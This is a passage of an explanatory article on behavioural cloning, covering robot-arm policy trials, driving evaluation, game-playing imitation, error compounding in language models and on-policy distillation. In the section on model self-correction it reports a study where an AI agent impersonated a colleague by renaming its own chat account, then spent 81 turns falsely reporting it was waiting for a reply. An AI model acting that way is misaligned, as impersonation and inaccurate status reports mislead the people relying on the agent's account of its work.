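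Cowling measured this noise by testing 12 networks twice on the same ten layouts of objects. A network's two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. Of the 120 pairs of trials, 40 had one success and one failure, close to the 44 expected if the two results were independent. Two networks tested ten times each have to differ by about six successes before the difference is good evidence that one is better.

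*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a way to compare policies with fewer trials. The test checks the evidence as results come in and stops once it is strong enough, which took up to 70% fewer trials than fixing the number in advance. It could distinguish policies sooner by scoring how far each attempt got instead of only whether it succeeded.

The people running the trials are another source of error. Cowling scored the attempts knowing which policy was running, then checked the 1,340 scores against the robot's recordings and found 27 that did not match. The corrections changed 16 successes to failures and 6 failures to successes.

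### One task on a cheap robot arm

The task in Cowling's study was to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. The arm costs a few hundred dollars in parts. Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned to control it from the demonstrations alone. The other two, SmolVLA and the much larger π0.5, had already trained on other robot data. The table shows success rates from 40 attempts each, or 20 to 50 for Diffusion Policy:

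| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average, so ACT reached 93% (interval 80% to 97%) with less than half an hour of recordings. When there were few demonstrations, π0.5 did much better than ACT because of its earlier training. With 100 or more, ACT did better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive from 40 attempts.

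With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 and 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 nearly all of these failures were gone. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball almost every time, and most of its remaining failures were in grasping.

#### Arms that never moved

Many failures had nothing to do with skill. In 282 of the 1,340 attempts, the arm never started. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy predicted chunks of about 1.6 seconds, so at the starting position its training examples often consisted entirely of staying still. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and retrained it, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. (The table shows the retrained version.)

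SmolVLA, trained with the pauses left in, failed to start moving in 94 of its 200 attempts. When it did start, it succeeded 66% of the time with 50 demonstrations and 71% with 200, so the drop in the table comes from freezing rather than from mistakes made after starting. ACT always started, and its chunks last 3.3 seconds, long enough to include the first movement. But chunk length can't fully explain the freezing, because π0.5 predicted chunks as short as SmolVLA's and never froze.

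#### What the comparison cannot settle

The way π0.5 learned from the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Cowling first adjusted the model by training small add-on matrices with 0.07% as many weights as the model, a popular way to save memory. The adjusted model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When Cowling instead trained every weight in the part of the network that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200. In one test, a larger step size raised the add-on version from 0 to 5 successes in 10, so the first result probably reflects poor settings rather than a limit of the method.

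Every policy of a given kind also trained for the same number of steps, however many demonstrations it had. π0.5 went through its data 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200, so its flat results beyond 25 demonstrations could mean that more data had stopped helping or that training had ended too soon. The policies also ran on different days, in light about half as bright as during recording.

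### Does practice on other tasks help?

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) tested whether a robot policy benefits from demonstrations of other tasks. The researchers trained a large diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of their own. They then trained it further on single tasks and compared it with policies trained only on the task being tested.

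They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. For each starting layout, a tester ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which, and matched the objects to an overlaid picture before every run. Other staff checked about a quarter of the scores and disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3% of those. Even with 50 trials, if a policy succeeds half the time, the interval for its true success rate runs from 37% to 63%.

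On tasks that were part of the broad training, the large policy did better overall, and broad training helped most when the robot met something its demonstrations did not cover. In normal conditions, the difference was clear on 2 of 3 real tasks but only 3 of 16 simulated ones. When simulated conditions were changed, it was clear on 10 of 16.

Five new real-world tasks, such as coring an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, were much harder. The large policy had a clearly higher success rate than the single-task policy on only two of them, but it got further through the task on four. On one, laying a breakfast table, it got further with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. The single-task policy never finished laying the table.

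Without the extra training on a single task, the large policy was no better than the single-task policies on any real task, and sometimes worse. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled its training data, which may have contributed. Extra training did not always help. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the further-trained policy succeeded only a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position.

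### Car parts in a test cell

Chisari and colleagues tested their policy on car-manufacturing tasks in a dedicated cell with even lighting and a plain background. Their network builds on a video model that had learned from millions of hours of footage, and it learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. They compared it with π0.5 and with a flow policy trained separately for each task. On arms with human-like hands, each policy had 20 attempts per task, or 18 for the cable:

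| Task | Video-based policy | Flow policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a control unit on a bracket | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Inserting a control unit into a fixture | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Sorting soft foam parts | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Routing a cable | 61% | 56% | 6% |

The differences on the first two tasks are large enough to be meaningful despite the small number of trials, but the 5-point lead over the flow policy in cable routing amounts to one extra success. On a second robot, which had simple grippers, the video-based policy and π0.5 both averaged 60% over two tasks. Since π0.5 had learned mostly from robots with grippers, its poor results with hands may be due more to the unfamiliar hardware than to the method.

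For the foam parts, the researchers also varied the amount of data, with 40 attempts for each network:

| Hours of demonstrations | Video-based policy | Flow policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 95% | – | – |
| 32 | 92.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The video-based policy did better with 8 hours of demonstrations with recorded actions than the other two did with 32. Those 8 hours exclude its video model's earlier training on the whole industrial collection, which included footage of the test tasks. The other two had not trained on that collection, so the footage may account for part of the advantage. Learning to predict video alongside actions also seems to help, since removing it from the training lowered success on the foam parts from 20 of 20 to 13 of 20.

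These are good results for difficult work, but a robot that misplaces three control units in twenty would still need someone beside it. Success rates can also change sharply with the hardware or the required precision. π0.5 placed Cowling's ball in about 70% of attempts but succeeded with only 10% of Guo and colleagues' plugs, even after five hours of demonstrations.

### Driving: a good plan on paper

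A driving network can be scored in two ways. In an open-loop test, the network outputs a path for each recorded moment, and software compares that path with what the driver did. The car never follows the network's path. In a closed-loop test, or rollout, the network controls the car, usually in a simulator.

A network can score much better in open loop than in closed loop. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) describes a network whose open-loop plans always reached the goal at two junctions without protected signals. In closed loop, it covered only 76% of the distance when going straight and 45% when turning right, because small drifts added up.

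Drift is only part of the reason. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop scores also penalise a safe plan that differs from the driver's, such as waiting when the driver chose to pull into a gap. Recorded road users do not react, so a plan that would have forced another car to brake may receive no penalty.

*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five well-known driving networks open-loop, by comparing their paths with recorded ones, and in simulation. VAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove best, completing 47% of the simulated scenarios. The open-loop test therefore did not identify the best driver, though the network with the largest error was also the worst driver.

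Better open-loop metrics score a planned path on collisions and progress rather than on its distance from the driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared one such metric with closed-loop results for eight methods. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Very cautious planners scored well on the open-loop metric but lost points in the simulator for driving too slowly or running out of time.

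#### How driving improves with data

The largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The network predicts the movements of the car and other road users step by step, choosing from a fixed set of small displacements much as a language model chooses words. Its error fell as a power law of the computing used for training, so each doubling of computing cut the error by about the same proportion. The best use of ten times more computing was to make the network about 4.3 times larger and train it on more data with the rest.

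Closed-loop driving in simulation also improved. Baniodeh and colleagues take this as evidence that open-loop scores may be more useful for developing planners than many researchers believe. The robot results are a reason for some caution. If error falls and driving improves as networks and datasets grow, the two will be correlated, even if error can't be used to tell which of two equally large networks drives better.

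In smaller studies, more data did not always improve driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that open-loop error also followed a power law, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving with more data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained clones on increasing numbers of traffic scenes. Their rates of colliding and leaving the road fell at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo had nearly 60 million half-minute segments and tried many network sizes, so a plateau in a smaller study may be due to the network or the variety of the scenes rather than a limit of imitation.

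Many driving systems do more than follow the first path the network proposes. Baniodeh and colleagues draw many possible futures and group similar ones together, which lets a small network compete with a larger one up to a point. The network that struggled at the two junctions drove more smoothly and consistently when it chose among several candidates at each step. Other systems add penalties for collisions or a reward, as Waymo's earlier work did. These additions make it hard to tell how much of a finished planner's skill comes from copying drivers.

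### Games: playing well or playing like a person

Developers can train a game-playing clone to win or to do what a human player would do. The difference is clearest in chess, where the strongest programs have long played far better than people and often choose moves few people would consider.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess networks built to predict human moves. Each network learned from online games between players within a narrow band of ratings. Maia picked the move the player made about half the time, more often than conventional chess engines did. Each network was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it had learned from.

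Half may sound low for a copy, but people disagree with one another. Suppose that, in some position, 50% of players choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third. No network that sees only the position can be right more than 50% of the time, and it achieves this by always naming the most popular move. A network that draws its moves with the players' own probabilities would match a given player only

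0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of the time. Yet over many games its choices would look more human, because real players do not always choose the most popular move. The best predictor of single moves is therefore not quite the best imitation of a person.

Programs built to win games have mostly used imitation as a starting point. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above about 84% of human players after learning only from recorded games. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In Minecraft, a network that Baker and colleagues trained to imitate the play in internet videos learned to gather wood and build a crafting table. It could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player about 20 minutes, but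 only after further training with a reward.

Yue and colleagues' game networks are closer in aim to Maia, since viewers judged them on how their play looked rather than on how often they would beat a person.

### General models that nobody trained on the task

Cloned policies now compete with general models that receive pictures and instructions and work out what to do without demonstrations of the task. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.6% on a single task in LIBERO-Plus, putting a mug in a microwave. LIBERO-Plus is a simulated robot benchmark that varies conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position. The score depended on adding an operator's corrections to the model's prompt.

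GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time even without corrections. This is arguably the more striking number, because Guo and colleagues chose their test tasks from those on which π0.5 did worst, even after it was trained on them. But GPT-6 Astra never completed the camera-and-tripod task without corrections.

GPT-6 Astra sets only occasional target positions, whereas Cowling's cloned policies ran on a consumer graphics card and sent the arm nearly 30 commands a second. A fast policy trained on demonstrations still has the advantage in work that needs constant small corrections, such as easing a plug into a socket.

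General models have the advantage over behavioural clones in slow games with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzles in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules it discovered in its own shorthand and used them to plan. A behavioural clone would have had no recordings to learn from. But a model that needs fewer moves than people does not play like them, so an engineer who wants a chess partner that makes a beginner's mistakes still needs records of beginners' games.

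## Does the same account hold for language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Pretraining on a large collection of documents and fine-tuning on example answers both reduce the standard loss of behavioural cloning, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded tokens. The main difference is that fine-tuning usually computes this loss only on the answer and treats the question as part of the observation.

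Suppose a recorded answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.53. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and −log 0.08 is also 2.53. Lowering the sum of the token losses therefore makes the complete answer more probable.

During training, the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use there is no recording, so the model predicts each token from text that includes its own earlier tokens. That text can therefore drift from anything in the training data, just as ALVINN's van could drift from the middle of the road.

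### Does accuracy fall exponentially with length?

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set out a common argument that long answers are bound to fail. Suppose that only one answer is right and that the model gets each token wrong with probability ε. It then completes an answer of n tokens without a mistake with probability

(1 − ε)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing no errors. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this argument in a 2023 talk, where he wrote on a slide that autoregressive language models were doomed.

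*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that the same formula makes small improvements valuable. The success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) steps, where ε is the error rate per step. This is 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 steps for 0.1%, so a model that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can handle tasks about ten times as long.

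The formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that any mistake ruins the answer, and that the model never corrects itself. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the first assumption, arguing that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, the chance of a perfect text is 81%. At the same error rates, the chance for a text of 10,000 tokens is 50% if it has only 60 key tokens, but 12% if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text, to 200.

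The length of a text can also be confused with the difficulty of the task. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five papers often cited as evidence that accuracy falls with length, and argues that accuracy in each falls with something other than length. In one, the harder questions required the model to combine more facts. When a question needed only one fact and a search tool retrieved the relevant passage, accuracy stayed at about 60% however long the full text was.

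Foster and colleagues gave a small language model a bracket task that comes close to the conditions of the simple argument, because one wrong bracket makes the whole string invalid. The copy fell further short on longer strings, but longer strings also required a more complex policy, so the experiment does not show that a fixed error rate per token was the cause.

#### Do models correct their mistakes?

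Language models sometimes adapt to their mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, read 63 failed runs by AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). They saw a marked improvement over GPT-4 in adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) estimated a small model's chance of reaching the right answer before and after each correction in its written reasoning. Most corrections changed that chance very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. All of these corrections came from solutions that eventually succeeded, so the sample probably overstates how useful correction is.

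Failed runs show the opposite. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

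The study shows that having the necessary evidence in the text is often not enough for an agent to notice an error and recover. Because it includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents do recover.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

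Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost always right at turn 100, so the length of the text did not cause their decline. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were no less affected.

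A robot arm can drift into an unfamiliar position, but a page of sums with many mistakes is a familiar kind of text for a language model. The next sum on such a page is more likely than usual to be wrong, so a model that continues with another mistake may be predicting the text quite accurately.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on success makes a model less likely to just continue the text. Another possible reason is that these models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the text helped models that did not reason first.

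Factual errors can spread in a similar way. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Two further tests count against the explanation that the model had learned the correct fact but was constrained by its first statement. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, and when Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. None of the original answers corrected the error, partly because the researchers had selected answers that built on it.

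### Are later steps of a long task harder?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applied the exponential argument to whole tasks. It suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work would succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. Ord later withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

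*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves cannot reveal how the failure rate changes during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of task. The chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of task length for the first kind, and with every 100 minutes for the second. The failure rate for each kind is constant, but the overall rate starts at 3.8% a minute and falls to 0.7% by 100 minutes, because almost all successes at that length are on tasks of the second kind.

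Zhao therefore compared identical steps inside shorter and longer tasks. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, both taken from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

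Steps the model had not yet reached were therefore making the earlier ones harder. Much of the effect came from the longer lists. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B did nearly as badly when Zhao gave it the lists for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 results. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th result and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task.

These are small models doing artificial sums, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents doing real work. But the results show that a step's error rate can depend on the task around it, which the formula (1 − ε)^n leaves out.

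### A shortcut that hides the plan

The exponential argument assumes that training has produced a model that predicts the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task where training fails to do this, and the model's errors start with its first choice.

The task is to find a route through a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. Suppose the paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The model receives the connections in random order:

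1→8, 3→9, 7→5, 9→4, 7→3, 5→1

It also receives the start, 7, and the goal, 8, and has to write 7, 5, 1, 8. The path is easy to find by working backwards, because only 1 leads to 8 and only 5 leads to 1.

But during training, the model predicts the third number from a text that already contains the recorded 5. It only has to find the connection that begins with 5, and the same kind of lookup then gives 8. Only the second number, where the model has to choose between 3 and 5, requires planning. Once the model has learned the lookup, predicting the rest of the path doesn't train it to work backwards.

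Learning the plan from the second number alone is much harder, because a partly correct plan still gives the wrong number. If the plan has five steps, each with 10 possible operations, there are 100,000 combinations. The loss does not show that a combination with four correct steps is better than one with none.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several kinds of network on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks did no better than choosing a path at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

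The shortcut resembles the one used by robots that copied their previous action. In both cases, the recording includes one of the demonstrator's earlier actions, so the network can easily predict the next one without learning the reason for it. Checking the model's text for mistakes as it writes would not be enough to fix this, because the model has not learned a plan to return to.

Even networks trained from scratch solved the task when the training answers were reversed (to 8, 1, 5, 7 in this example), because each number then follows from a simple lookup. Another remedy replaced the recorded answer in the input with meaningless placeholders, so the networks had to compute the path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not fit even the training data.

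Language models may still be able to plan despite this failure. A model that writes out its reasoning could list the path backwards before giving its answer, and would then need only lookups. But training text that contains only finished answers has no examples of that intermediate step.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can occur even when a model predicts the recordings perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings leave out this knowledge and show only that the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

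A model that copies these recordings opens a box at random. It then predicts with probability 1 that the box contains the prize, when the correct probability is ½, because the opened box always contained the prize in the recordings.

The error comes from how the model updates its estimate of where the prize is. After a demonstrator opens box 1, the weight for each location is

P(location) × P(opening box 1 | location)

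This gives ½ × 1 for box 1 and ½ × 0 for box 2, so the prize must be in box 1. The calculation is right for a demonstrator who knew the location. The model had no information about the location, so its choice is not evidence of where the prize is, and the calculation should leave out the second factor. Both locations then keep a weight of ½. Ortega and colleagues call this treating the action as an intervention. The model should still learn from whether the box contains the prize, but not from its choice to open it.

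In the highway example, a missing tail light made the copy act at random. Here, the missing information also makes the copy mispredict the results of its own actions. The problem disappears if the observation shows where the prize is, because the choice then adds no information about its location.

The same thing can happen in text. Someone who says what is on a menu has usually read it, so the speakers in a recorded conversation normally go on to treat the statement as true. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that there are tacos, and goes back to saying there are cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

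*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested this with a game in which the player has to open a padlock with a 15-bit code. The recorded players knew the code and always opened the lock on the first try. The trained model had to guess the part of the code that changed from game to game, but then behaved as if it had solved the puzzle. Fine-tuning the model on its own games reduced the problem, since those games included what happens after a guess.

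The effect of wrong answers in Sinha and colleagues' running totals may have a similar cause. To a model that predicts text, a series of mistakes is evidence that the writer is careless, even if the model made the mistakes itself.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers often fine-tune a small model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, the teacher. In the full form of this method, called distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the student receives only the tokens the teacher wrote, the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning (*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, 2026), and the teacher is another demonstrator.

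In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had learned its style better than its knowledge. More targeted tests showed that fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

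Copying works better when the recordings show how to do a specific kind of task. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small models to use websites by fitting them to recordings of GPT-5.5 completing tasks similar to the test tasks. GPT-5.5 itself succeeded in 70.9% of the test tasks. Qwen 3.5 4B, the smallest Qwen model they tested, succeeded in 1.0% before training and 29.8% after.

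The student's success rate depended heavily on what the recording included. At each step, the teacher wrote its reasoning, a plan and notes, along with an action such as a click. A student trained to copy only the actions succeeded in 9.7% of tasks. The agents' input contained only the current web page and their own earlier responses, so a student that had not learned to take good notes could lose track of what it had found on earlier pages.

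### Having the teacher score the student's own text

The remaining gap may arise because the recordings show only what GPT-5.5 does on pages it reached itself, while the student's mistakes take it to other pages. DAgger addresses this problem by having the demonstrator supply the correct actions for situations the network reaches. Its counterpart for language models is *on-policy distillation*, in which the teacher scores text that the student has written.

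*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The student writes an answer to a question. At every position in that answer, both models calculate their probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. A common loss is the reverse KL divergence, which for one position is

sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

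where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.6 × log 6 + 0.4 × log 0.44 = 0.75. It falls to zero when the two models agree. After adjusting the student's weights, the computer has it write new answers and repeats the process.

Comparing every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory. The most common version, which also uses the least memory, compares only the token the student generated. Another version compares the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability.

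A human demonstrator in DAgger has to name the right action in thousands of situations, but a teacher model can score a whole answer in one pass. Those scores are only useful if the teacher can continue well from the student's mistakes. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that developers usually fine-tune only on teacher solutions that reach the right answer, whereas on-policy distillation passes on all the teacher's tendencies, including its errors.

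A model can sometimes teach itself if no stronger teacher is available. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which one copy of a model writes an answer and another copy, given extra information such as a worked solution, scores it. The first copy then learns to do as well as the second without that information.

It may not be necessary to keep collecting new answers as the student improves. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on a fixed set of answers the student wrote beforehand often works better. It recommends choosing between the two methods based on how closely the student and teacher agree at the start. This challenges DAgger's repeated rounds of data collection but not its central idea, since the teacher still scores situations that the student reached.

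#### When the teacher's probabilities are secret

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide for their strongest models. Ishmam and Marino therefore used GPT-5.5 as an editor. The student first cloned GPT-5.5's recordings, then attempted the training tasks by itself. For each failed attempt, GPT-5.5 found the first mistake and rewrote the student's responses from that step onward, based on the pages the student had seen. The student then trained on the corrected attempts.

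This raised the success rate of Qwen 3.5 4B from 29.8% with plain fine-tuning to 41.1%. A 9B version of Qwen improved from 25.2% to 34.6%, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B from 29.4% to 39.8%. Training for longer on the original recordings did not give the same improvement. Reinforcement learning with a reward for completed tasks brought the smallest Qwen model to only 30.4%.

When GPT-5.5 instead took over after the mistake and finished the task itself, the same Qwen student reached only 25.6%, probably because the rest of the recording again showed pages that the student would not have reached. The wording of the corrections also mattered. GPT-5.5's reasoning was so unlike the student's that much of the training went into copying its phrasing, while the corrected action made up only a few percent of the loss. Giving GPT-5.5 examples of the student's writing to imitate raised the success rate from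 33.0% to 41.1%.

These tests used copies of websites running on the researchers' own computers. On live websites, even the students trained on corrected attempts completed fewer than 8% of the tasks.

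## Can the copy outperform the people it was recorded from?

The small models that learned from GPT-5.5 how to use websites all stayed well below its success rate. Even a perfect copy would only have matched it, because a network that gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator in every situation produces the same distribution of runs, and therefore the same average result. A copy can outperform the demonstrator only if it acts differently in ways that improve its results.

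More data and larger networks bring a copy closer to the demonstrator's level, but not past it. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) cloned game-playing networks on eight Atari games, using about a billion recorded steps for each. In seven games the best clones reached the demonstrator's score, and the researchers did not expect more computing to improve them further. In NetHack, a much harder game, clones of a hand-written program scored below the program's average of about 17,000. Human players average about 127,000, so even a perfect copy of that program would score far below them.

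### Discarding slips

The flight-simulator autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they copied. Michie and colleagues had seen the same thing in their 1990 work on pole-balancing, and researchers called it the clean-up effect. According to Bain and Sammut, the pilots' logs contained many unnecessary movements, some caused by inconsistency and some made to correct for lapses of attention. The learning program removed branches of its decision trees that fitted only a few examples, which eliminated most of these movements. The researchers kept pruning each tree until it could no longer fly the aircraft, then used the smallest version that could. Some of the smoothness came from the autopilot setting each control to the average of its latest commands, rather than from learning.

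*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reports that clones occasionally surpassed their originals in every area researchers had tried, including cranes and metalworking machines, but were often fragile. In Bratko's own pole-balancing study, two students who had learned the task spent about a week writing programs to do what they did, and none of the programs worked. One student then recorded two careful runs, and a learning program produced several working controllers from 20 seconds of data. The controller Bratko examined balanced the pole well but did not copy the student's technique faithfully, since it changed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student had.

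A neural network can outperform its demonstrator by always taking its most probable action, which filters out occasional mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 decisions, the demonstrator gets each one right with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the run. The demonstrator succeeds in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of runs. A network that learns these probabilities and samples its actions from them also succeeds in 12%, but one that always takes the most probable action succeeds every time. Training with squared error has a similar effect on continuous actions such as steering, because it averages out the demonstrator's random wobbles around the right angle.

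The demonstrator doesn't even have to be right most of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered a demonstrator who acts at random with some probability and otherwise chooses the best action. If there are four possible actions and the demonstrator acts randomly 80% of the time, the best action is still the most probable, with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 for each of the others.

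This argument assumes unlimited data for every situation, but long tasks with frequent slips can require exponentially more data. Sriraman and colleagues tested this by having a model add 31 numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 7. The model learned from a teacher that slipped on 20% of steps, so only about one 31-step run in 1,000 had no slips. Having the noisy teacher score the student's own attempts worked much better than cloning, both on this task and on school mathematics problems.

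### A vote among weak players

Recordings of several people offer another way to improve on each of them. Suppose three chess players each choose the right move with probability 0.6, independently of one another, and there is only one plausible wrong move. The majority is right if all three players are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With 11 such players the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 players about 98%.

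A network trained on all the players' games learns what share of players choose each move. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all players contribute equally in every situation, a network that picks moves at random in those proportions earns the average of the players' rewards, so it cannot outperform the best player. Always picking the most popular move instead amounts to taking a vote among the players.

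Engineers control this choice with a setting called the temperature, τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At temperatures close to zero, the network almost always picks the most probable move.

#### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each network had 50 million weights and received only the text of the moves, with no picture of the board and no rules. Each then played 300 games against the program Stockfish, set to three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

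At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,500 is expected to score about 95% against one rated 1,000. The comparison with people is indirect because the networks' ratings come from games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 1, neither network outperformed the best players in its data.

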